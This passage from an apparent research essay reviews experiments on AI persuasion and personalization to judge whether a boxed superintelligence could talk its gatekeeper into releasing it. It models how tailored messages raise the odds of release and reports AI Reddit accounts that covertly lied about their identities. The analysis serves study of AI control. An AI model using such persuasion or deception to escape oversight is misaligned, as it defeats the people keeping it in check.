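| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
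| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The general message did best overall. Its lead of 1.4 points over the correctly tailored message could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23), but it was significantly more persuasive on China and NATO. Messages tailored to incorrect facts had half the effect of the general message.

Giving GPT-4 more facts made little difference. Each extra fact raised the effect by an average of 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and messages based on nine facts did about as well as messages based on one. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but the researchers tested six characteristics, so this difference could be due to chance.

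Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in each group believe, or reduced them to a stereotype. A message that assumes all farmers worry about fuel prices won't suit a farmer who doesn't. Another possibility is that the best argument for a policy is the same for every reader, so that a nurse and a builder would find the same case for sanctions strongest.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion, as a boxed AI would have to do with a committed gatekeeper. Software randomly assigned participants to one of four approaches or to a control group that read or talked about board games:

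- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's demographic and political answers
- a conversation in which GPT-4 wrote six times and argued directly
- a conversation of the same length using motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change

Most of the approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between the tailored and general messages, although the researchers had expected each approach to work better than the one before it. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on opinions about immigration.

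GPT-4 had the personal data in both kinds of conversation, so only a comparison of the two single-message groups can show what the data added. Each group had just over 300 people per experiment. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

The researchers also had a language model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The summaries of tailored and general messages largely overlapped, so GPT-4 seems to have used the personal data mainly to present the same arguments differently. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the rejoinder that an AI would find a different argument for each gatekeeper.

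### Three ways of personalizing a conversation

A conversation gives an AI more chances to use what it knows about someone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doing so makes the AI more persuasive, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. AI models later beat champion debaters using an information-heavy approach suggested by the same experiments.

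Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their opinion in writing. They then talked with a model that tried to change their mind, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- They added the person's rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
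- They fine-tuned models, which means training them further, on persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of these examples came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and how important they found the issue.
- They gave the same data to a reward model, a second AI that predicted which reply would change the person's mind most.

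At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how much the participant's opinion had changed. Software then randomly decided whether the reward model received a new participant's personal data.

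Across all three methods combined, personal data raised persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The interval excludes zero, so the data probably helped, but the average conversation in these experiments moved people by 9.4 points, more than twenty times as much.

Of the systems in these experiments, the reward model most closely resembles the AI in the rejoinder. It had records of how tens of thousands of people had responded to arguments, and it could use them to choose a reply for one person. It still gained little from personal data, which is evidence against the rejoinder, at least for the kinds of data and models involved.

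Still, the reward model could only choose among 12 replies that one model had written from the same instructions. If they all made similar arguments, even perfect knowledge of the listener would not have helped much. The researchers note that choosing among replies written with different strategies might work better. A superintelligence could also write an appeal unlike any of the 12.

### What raised persuasion more

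Hackenburg and colleagues found several other changes that made models more persuasive, most of them by much more than personal data did.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
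| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | 3.50 |

The figures for the reward model include conversations in which it had no personal data. It mostly learned what persuades people in general. A small open model that can run on a laptop moved people by about 6 points without the reward model and about 9 points with it, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations produced no significant gain.

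The effect of computation is an average across many models. Among commercial models alone, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, probably because companies trained them differently after the initial stage. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet the difference in their persuasiveness was eight times the gain from personal data.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Two others told the model to adapt to the person, either by tying its case to the listener's core values (moral reframing) or by drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Both did significantly worse than the basic instruction. An instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction.

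This is evidence against the idea that an AI persuades best by studying its listener. But the test put deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because conversations had at most ten turns, and a model that used several of them to listen had fewer left to argue. A gatekeeper who works with an AI for months would give it enough time for both. Moral reframing also requires knowing the listener's values accurately, and many of the models had to guess them.

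Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. If that relationship is causal, personal data had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

When told to use information, that model made more claims, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to be why the instruction made it more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

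The researchers also used software to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions, training and use of personal data. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed with the statement, as a gatekeeper would disagree with a request for release. They contained about 22 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6. An AI can therefore be much more persuasive than average, but most of the improvement probably comes from choices that would work on any listener.

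A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. This suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first, so waiting a month before any release could protect a gatekeeper considerably.

### A profile inferred from Reddit posts

In all these experiments, participants supplied their own personal data. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead had an AI infer it from people's writing, so their experiment tested the first two links of the rejoinder together.

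The researchers used Change My View, a Reddit community with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract about the experiment, reports that the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

For the personalized replies, one language model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models used these guesses to write 16 possible replies. An AI judge compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner. General replies went through the same process without these guesses. A third kind came from a model fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas.

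| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| General | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by other Reddit users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The profile was associated with a gain of 1.2 points over the general replies, which were themselves 14.1 points ahead of the human ones. If the 478 posts were split evenly between the three kinds of AI reply, the true effect of the profile could be anything from about 7 points worse to 10 points better. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful gain from profiling, but it provides no evidence of one.

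The difference may be small because each poster had already stated an opinion and usually the reasons for it. The general replies could answer those reasons without knowing the poster's age or politics. Wrong guesses probably don't explain the small difference, since GPT-4 identified similar facts from Reddit comments about 85 percent of the time in earlier tests.

The Reddit users had not consented to take part. The researchers did not disclose that an AI was writing the accounts' replies, and planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended. According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

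The full study remains unpublished, which makes the results harder to assess. The researchers excluded more than half of the posts because those posts had since been deleted. If users were more likely to delete a post after one kind of reply than after another, the comparison would be biased.

### Tailored analogies, food and advertisements

More recent experiments have found that personalization can fail in other ways. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city planning flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. In some versions, the assistant used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies to explain its points.

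When the assistant's tone was neutral, the analogies reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant that combined analogies with praise and emojis did about as well as the plain, neutral one. The differences between versions had no detectable effect on people's decisions. With every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking with the assistant.

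Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the argument, since they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the floods. The assistant also told people that it was basing its explanations on their background, which may have made them suspicious. A skilled persuader would be less obvious. Everyone received the same arguments, so the experiment shows the effect of tailoring how an argument is presented, not of choosing a different argument for each person.

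Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, report a more positive result from China. DeepSeek-V3 discussed genetically modified food with 813 people in four groups. It received each person's demographics, their opinions about the food's risks, both or neither. Attitudes toward the food improved in all four groups, by an average of 0.85 points on a 7-point scale. The improvement was 0.19 points larger with both kinds of data than with neither (P = 0.03). Neither kind made a significant difference by itself.

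An extra 0.19 points on this scale equals about 3 points out of 100, which would be far more than the gain in the British experiments. But the group for which the model had both kinds of data happened to start 0.16 points less favourable than the group for which it had neither, and ended only 0.04 points more favourable. Groups that start low by chance tend to rise towards the average anyway, so personalization may have caused only part of the extra improvement, or none of it.

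The benefit was also statistically significant only among people who already viewed the food fairly favourably. Among the sceptics, who are more like a gatekeeper determined to keep the box shut, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people compared advertisements that an AI and human experts had written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The participants preferred the AI's version 51.1 percent of the time. This shows that AI can write such advertisements as well as human experts, but it doesn't show that tailoring an advertisement to personality makes it work better.

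In a separate experiment with 800 people, the advertisements used general techniques, such as citing an authority or pointing to a product's popularity. People preferred the AI's version to the human-written one 59.1 percent of the time. The AI clearly outperformed human writers only when neither tailored the message to personality. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of images, so this doesn't prove that AI is better at general persuasion than at personalization.

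### Comparison groups and small samples

The data most clearly support two explanations for the conflicting results: researchers used different comparison groups, and many of their samples were small. Three other possible explanations are that ratings of persuasiveness differ from changes of opinion, that conversation already reveals people's reasons, and that demographic data contains too little information to be useful.

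The result for the NATO messages depends on the comparison. Correctly tailored messages did 4.7 points better than incorrectly tailored ones, a highly significant difference, but 2.8 points worse than the general message. Without the general message, Hackenburg and Margetts could have reported a clear success for personalization on this issue. Many of the positive results, including those from the Facebook campaigns, come from experiments that compared matched messages only with mismatched ones. The well-known 81 percent increase in the odds of agreement has a similar problem, because it was measured against a human opponent.

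Differences in comparison groups can't explain all of the differences in results, because a few tailored messages beat general ones, including the advertisements for Rome and the appeals in the second charity experiment. An advertisement for a trip can offer different things to different people, whereas a policy such as sanctions on China is the same for every reader. Opening the box is also the same act for every gatekeeper, though the AI could promise each one different benefits.

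Small samples make such successes hard to interpret. Suppose personal data adds 0.43 points, and the final opinions of people who started with the same opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. With 300 people in each group, the chance of a significant result in either direction would be about 6 percent. To be significant, a measured gain would have to be at least 2.4 points, more than five times the true gain.

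If researchers are more likely to publish significant results than disappointing ones, small published experiments tend to exaggerate the benefit. This may have happened here, since the experiments with the largest gains had a few hundred people in each comparison, while those with thousands found little or nothing.

Most of the political experiments are compatible with a gain of about half a point. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, personal facts added an estimated 0.22 standard deviations, or 5.5 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 11. For the single messages that Hackenburg and Margetts tested, the interval runs from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8. Averaged over all their issues, both experiments are consistent with the much more precise estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues,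 although personalization appeared to work only in the first.

### Ratings, reasons and thin data

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies measured persuasion. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues reported that tailoring worked, but they relied mainly on ratings of persuasiveness. The large experiments that found little benefit from tailoring measured people's opinions after the message, and some also measured them before.

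Hackenburg and Margetts measured both how persuasive people judged the messages to be and how much the messages changed their opinions. People who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 points more likely than readers of the general one to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the tailored messages changed opinions no more than the general ones did. Readers can apparently notice that a message suits people like them without finding it more convincing.

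However, ratings did not make personalization look better in the second charity experiment. Salvi and colleagues measured changes of opinion instead, and their best estimate of personalization's effect was still positive. Differences between ratings and opinions therefore explain some of the results but not the overall pattern.

Personal data may also add little because people already tell the AI the most useful personal information, their own reasons, during the conversation. This could explain why adding people's written reasons to a model's instructions helped so little.

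If this were the main explanation, personal data should help more in single messages, where the AI gets no replies. But the two experiments with single political messages found no benefit. They used demographic and political facts instead of people's reasons, so the comparison isn't exact. A better test would compare an AI's best general message with a single message it wrote after reading the person's written reasons.

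Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who support psychological targeting, explained the poor results differently in a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts. They argued that ten simple demographic facts were too little to work with, and that richer psychological data would do better. They also thought GPT-4 had barely personalized its messages.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the personalization was slight and that other methods might succeed. But they were puzzled by the claim that the failure was to be expected, since decades of research show that characteristics such as party, race and age strongly influence political opinions. Campaigns can also obtain these facts far more easily than personality scores.

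Later results weaken the objection about thin data without settling it. In the experiments with 76,977 people, some of the AI systems had information on what a person thought, why they thought it, how confident they were and how much the issue mattered to them. A persuader would find this more useful than a list of demographics, but the gain from personalization was still below 1 point. In China, giving the model people's opinions about the risks of genetically modified food did not help significantly unless it also had their demographics.

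None of these large experiments gave the AI a personality profile, years of private messages, or a secret fear or old promise that might matter more to a gatekeeper than age, party or stated opinions. Experiments that did use personality mostly had small samples, relied on ratings or lacked a general message for comparison. Personalization may therefore have added so little because the data was thin, but nobody has yet shown in a large experiment that richer psychological data would add much more.

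## What a far better model of one person could add

Experiments with today's models cannot directly show how much a superintelligence would gain from studying one gatekeeper. The gain from tailoring depends on how accurately the AI predicts the listener's responses, how many messages it can choose from, and how much the listener's responses to those messages would differ. A superintelligence could predict people far better than GPT-4 and consider far more messages. But it could not increase the difference between how its gatekeeper would respond to any two messages.

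### Choosing the best of many messages

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how these quantities combine. Suppose an AI has *k* messages that have the same average effect across a large crowd. Their effects on one gatekeeper vary independently around that average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The AI's predictions of these effects have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, and it sends the message with the largest predicted effect.

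If a computer draws *k* random numbers from a standard bell curve, the largest of them averages *m*, which is 0.56 for two draws and 3.24 for a thousand. The AI's highest prediction is therefore about *m* standard deviations above average. Because the predictions are imperfect, the true effect of the chosen message is only ρ times as far above average, which gives

gain = ρσ*m*

This is the gain over a general message, since all the messages are equally good on average. The table shows the gain in percentage points when σ is 3.

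| Messages to choose from | *m* | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 4.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 8.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 13.13 |

Proponents of the rejoinder can point out that an AI gains 0.51 points if it predicts people poorly and chooses between two messages, but 8.75 points, about seventeen times as much, from the same person if it predicts people very well and chooses among a thousand. Experiments in which a weak model chose among a few similar messages could therefore have missed most of what a superintelligence would gain.

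Sceptics can reply that extra messages soon stop helping much, since going from a thousand to a million raises the gain by only half. The gain is also proportional to σ, which depends on people and not on the AI's intelligence. If σ were 0.3 instead of 3, an AI that predicted perfectly and had a thousand messages would gain less than 1 point.

The messages also have to differ in substance. Choosing among a thousand paraphrases of one appeal is little better than using the original. Some people are easily moved by any message, and knowing this doesn't help the AI choose one. If the effects of any two messages correlate at 0.75 across people, only the remaining quarter of the variance is useful for choosing between them. The useful standard deviation is then √0.25, or half, of the total, so the gain from choosing is half what it would be if the effects were uncorrelated.

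### The quantities nobody has measured

Existing experiments cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured a 0.43-point gain from personal data. In some of their conversations, a reward model chose among at least 12 replies. If the whole gain had come from one such choice, ρσ would be 0.43/1.63, or about 0.26.

That result would fit σ = 3 and ρ = 0.09, meaning that messages differ widely in their effect on the same person but the AI could barely predict how. It would fit σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.88 equally well, in which case the AI would already predict people almost perfectly and have little left to gain. A superintelligence with a thousand messages and ρ = 0.9 would gain 8.75 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The calculation is rough, because the 0.43 points combine several methods and the reward model chose a new reply at every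 turn.

σ is hard to measure because nobody can read two messages about the same question as if each were the first. Researchers can look for it indirectly by comparing large groups. If a message affects people differently, its readers' opinions should end up more spread out than those of people who did not read it. But if opinions would otherwise have a standard deviation of 15 points, effects with a spread of 3 points would raise it only to about 15.3. An experiment would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Even then, the result would not show whether some people moved more because they are easy to persuade or because that particular message suited them.

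Some evidence suggests that people respond very differently to the same attempt at persuasion. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) reanalyses survey data from a Russian election and finds highly varied effects on voting. The argument that a better model of a person would make persuasion more effective depends on such variation, but the variation doesn't show that another message would have persuaded the voters who resisted.

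Political campaigns avoid the problem by testing messages on the public. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. A campaign can find its best advertisement this way without predicting how any individual will respond. A boxed AI can't use this method because it has only one gatekeeper to test messages on.

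### From a shift in opinion to a chance of release

Suppose a tailored message raises gatekeepers' agreement that the AI should go free by 9 points out of 100. Opening the box is a yes-or-no act, so the share of gatekeepers the message would lead to release the AI depends on how many were already close to doing it, and need not be 9 percent.

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated experiment on greenhouse gas regulation. A message shifts the underlying attitudes of Democrats and Republicans by the same amount. But the share who support regulation changes more in one party than in the other, because more of that party's members were already close to switching from no to yes.

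In the case of a boxed AI, suppose that willingness to release it follows a bell curve across gatekeepers and days, and that a gatekeeper opens the box only when their willingness is at least 4 standard deviations above average. The chance of that is 0.003 percent, or about 1 in 31,600. If the AI raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above the new average, and the chance rises to 0.023 percent, or about 1 in 4,300.

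A modest shift has made release about seven times as likely. If the threshold were 1 standard deviation away, the same shift would only double the chance, from 16 to 31 percent. Proponents can fairly stress the sevenfold increase, although sceptics are also right that 0.023 percent is still tiny. That small chance would be less reassuring over a long posting. If the gatekeeper's willingness varied independently from day to day, the shift would raise the chance of at least one release in 180 days from 0.6 to 4.1 percent.

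Half a standard deviation may also be more than tailoring can achieve. If gatekeepers' opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, half of that is 12.5 points, but the most accurate AI with a thousand messages gained only 8.75. That smaller gain would make release about four times as likely. The half-point gain from two messages would make it only about 9 percent more likely. All these figures assume that willingness to open the box changes in proportion to agreement on a questionnaire, which nobody has shown.

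The sevenfold increase also depends heavily on the assumption that willingness still follows a normal distribution so far from the average. The table repeats the calculation for other distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Distribution of willingness | Chance before the shift | Chance after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 times |
| Logistic (somewhat fatter tails) | 0.071% | 0.175% | 2.5 times |
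| Student's *t* with 3 degrees of freedom (much fatter tails) | 0.31% | 0.45% | 1.5 times |
| Uniform (no tails) | 0% | 0% | None |

With fatter tails, the shift raises the chance of release by a smaller factor, but that chance is much higher to begin with. Before any shift, the chance in the third row is about a hundred times the chance in the first. In the last row, nobody's willingness is more than 1.7 standard deviations above average, so a small shift has no effect. A gatekeeper whom no message could move would fit this last row.

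Opinion surveys cannot show which distribution is right. Observing an event that happens once in 31,600 conversations would typically take tens of thousands of realistic games, and players have reported only a few dozen games of any kind.

### Full profiles of simulated people

A far better model of one person would need far better data than six demographic facts. Some researchers have tested richer profiles on simulated people, which costs little and lets them know everything about the person. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model play "clients" with detailed profiles covering traits such as personality, occupation and speaking style. Ten models tried to persuade these clients to change an opinion, adopt a healthier outlook or do someone a favour. The model that played the clients was one of the ten, and it also scored the results.

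When the persuaders received a client's full profile and planned around it, their scores for persuasive effect rose by an average of 18 percent, or roughly 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. All ten models improved. Han and colleagues also gave two persuaders a profile guessed from the conversation. Their scores rose by 6.4 percent when an ordinary model guessed the profile and by 9.1 percent when a small model trained for the task did.

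As the rejoinder predicts, an AI that started with no information about a simulated client worked out a profile as they talked and became more persuasive. But the researchers had instructed the client to behave according to its profile, which almost guarantees that fitting a message to the profile will help. A human gatekeeper has no such instructions, and the considerations that would move them may not appear in any profile.

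The results for wrong profiles are less favourable to a boxed AI. Han and colleagues gave the same two persuaders the profile least like the real client's. In debates, both scored slightly higher than with no profile, perhaps because planning helped them even when the facts were wrong. When they asked clients for favours, both scored lower, with the weaker persuader falling from 4.12 to 3.02. Opening a box is more like granting a favour than losing a debate, so an AI that misread its gatekeeper might do better without a profile.

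The researchers compared some of the simulated clients with the five people they represented. Across 50 conversations, the scores for persuading a person and for persuading that person's simulated version had a moderate correlation of 0.45. Five people are too few to show how well this would hold for others.

### Predicting what changes a real person's mind

Tests on real people give the rejoinder less support. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which replies on Reddit's Change My View had changed the original poster's mind. For each discussion, the researchers had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments by the original poster, far more than the 100 that the Zurich researchers' system read for each person.

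One measure is how often a model ranks a reply that changed the person's mind above one that did not. Guessing would score 50 percent. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, scored 65.4 percent without the person's history. The researchers then trained one system to search the history for relevant posts and another to turn them into a short profile. With that profile, Llama scored 68.3 percent.

More personal data did not always help. An existing method that combined a summary with selected posts lowered Llama's score to 63.5 percent. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2 percent without any history, and every kind of profile lowered its score. A persuader can evidently have a lot of information about someone and still be misled by irrelevant details.

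The researchers also listed the five records that were most useful to each model for predicting a person's reactions. On average, any two models' lists had only about 1.25 records in common. The researchers conclude that a profile has to suit the model that uses it. But many of these records may have helped only by chance, because a record that revealed something important about the person should have helped several models.

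These models are much weaker than today's, and they predicted the success of replies other people had written. Still, this test comes closer to measuring ρ than a personality test does, because the models had to predict whether a particular message changed a particular person's mind. Most of their success came from reading the discussion itself, and the person's history added little.

### Simulated copies of individuals

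An AI could also build a simulated copy of its gatekeeper and try out messages on it. Researchers call such copies digital twins and test them by comparing their answers with those of the real people. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built copies of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, thinking and finances. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their copies answered the same questions.

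On average, the copies' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20. Copies based on 14 demographic facts reached 0.145, so hundreds of further answers added little. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do clearly better. With σ = 3 and a thousand messages, a correlation of 0.20 would give a gain of 1.9 points. But that correlation measures how well the copies distinguish between people on the same question. Choosing a message requires predicting how the effects of many messages would differ for the same person, which these studies did not test.

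The copies' answers also varied too little, less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the demographic copies than to those of the people they represented. The copies did worse on politics and on questions where people care how their answers look to others. A gatekeeper deciding whether to break an important rule would probably care a great deal about how the decision looked to others.

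Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got much better results. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Copies based only on demographics matched people's answers to a standard social survey 60.4 percent of the time, about as well as always choosing the most common answer. Copies based on the interviews and surveys together matched 72.8 percent of the time. People repeated their own answers two weeks later only 79.5 percent of the time, so the richer data closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic copies and people's own consistency.

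Several differences could explain why these copies did better. Park, Zou and colleagues used a newer model and asked familiar survey questions, while Peng and colleagues wrote or chose new studies in many fields. The newer copies were also closer to the individuals than to demographic stereotypes, reversing one of the earlier copies' main failures. Their success suggests that better models and data can raise ρ considerably, at least for opinions people have already formed.

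The improvement disappeared when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games in which they could, for example, share money with a stranger or keep it. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies based on demographics missed people's choices by an average of 0.27, and the richer copies missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. A two-hour interview therefore helped the AI predict what people would say but not what they would do with real money. This matters for the gatekeeper because releasing an AI is an action.

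The copies also exaggerated the effects of experiments. In five experiments with known results, even the richest copies typically showed effects about five times as large as real people did. An AI that rehearsed on such a copy would be far too confident that its message would work. But to choose the best message, it only needs to rank the messages correctly, and the copies ranked the experiments well, with simulated and real effect sizes correlating at 0.92. That correlation comes from only five experiments, each averaged over the whole sample, so it doesn't show that a copy could correctly rank different appeals to one person.

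A long acquaintance may matter less than proponents expect. When the researchers removed 80 percent of each roughly two-hour interview, the accuracy of copies based on interviews fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The AI could therefore learn much of what an interview reveals in less than half an hour.

Other copies had only social media posts to work from. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4 and three small open models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users would. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently make their answers more accurate, and adding more text did not steadily help. The models did worst on people with unusual personalities. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's estimates of openness were off by about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and about 0.2 for the most open.

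These models are old, but the pattern matters for the rejoinder, which depends on finding what is unusual about a gatekeeper. A model that assumes people are close to average will do well on most people and badly on the rest. An AI that misses what is unusual about a gatekeeper has little reason to choose a different message from the one it would use for an average person.

### Heart rate and pupil size

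An AI might learn more from how its gatekeeper feels at a given moment than from their lasting traits. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people in virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

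Before people knew, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with the data than without it, or about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

That is more than twenty times the gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found from personal data, but the estimate is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or about 1 to 18 on a 100-point scale.

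The experiment doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. The conversations that included the data also included instructions to adapt, so the instructions alone may have produced part of the effect. In these conversations, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might have worked just as well without a heart monitor.

After the researchers revealed the sensing, the data's advantage in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but they found no clear drop in the data's effect on opinions. A gatekeeper who learned about such sensing might therefore dislike the AI's arguments more without resisting them better. But a laboratory can easily prevent a boxed AI from reading its gatekeeper's body by not connecting a sensor. An AI with only a text channel would have to rely on clues such as typing speed and pauses, which the laboratory could hide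 by delivering each message after a fixed delay.

### Why AI persuasion seems weaker outside the laboratory

If AI can already out-argue champion debaters, its influence should be visible in public life. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for that influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI and acknowledged that the ads had not been very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly.

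The election result alone is weak evidence. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and watching a video made with AI is very different from talking with an AI. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful late persuasion by Republicans should have led polls to underestimate the Republicans. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide an effect of a point or two.

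Chatbots that text voters offer a closer comparison. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The chatbot held a long conversation with at most about 1 in 300 of its targets. This shows how hard it was to start a conversation, but not how persuasive the chatbot was once it had one.

Foreign propaganda has also had little success. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

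In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) also argues that getting people's attention is harder than getting them to agree. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which using a language model does not remove.

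Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion for the research group Forethought. Linch's best guess is that AI is, overall, more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. Persuasion here includes building relationships, shaping what people want and spreading new ideologies, as well as winning arguments. Linch is moderately uncertain, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

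The Zurich researchers' covert test on Reddit is an exception that Linch takes seriously. In a test by OpenAI, human raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. On Reddit, the researchers' AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts also lied freely, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks the lying makes the test more realistic, because an AI trying to seize power would probably lie too.

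### A listener who has to listen

Defenders of the rejoinder have a good answer to much of the field evidence. A gatekeeper's job is to read what the boxed AI writes, so the AI doesn't have to compete with other messages, get past a spam filter or persuade a stranger to reply. It therefore doesn't face the main obstacle that Tadepalli and Simon describe. In this respect, a gatekeeper is more like a participant in an experiment than a voter who ignores a text message.

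The Reddit results support this answer. People who post on Change My View have asked for arguments, so they were already paying attention, and the AI was far more persuasive than other users. But using profiles of the posters added almost no detectable benefit, which suggests that an attentive listener is in more danger from good general arguments than from tailored ones. Some of the AI accounts' success may also have come from false identities, such as a trauma counsellor, which a boxed AI could not use with someone who knows it is an AI.

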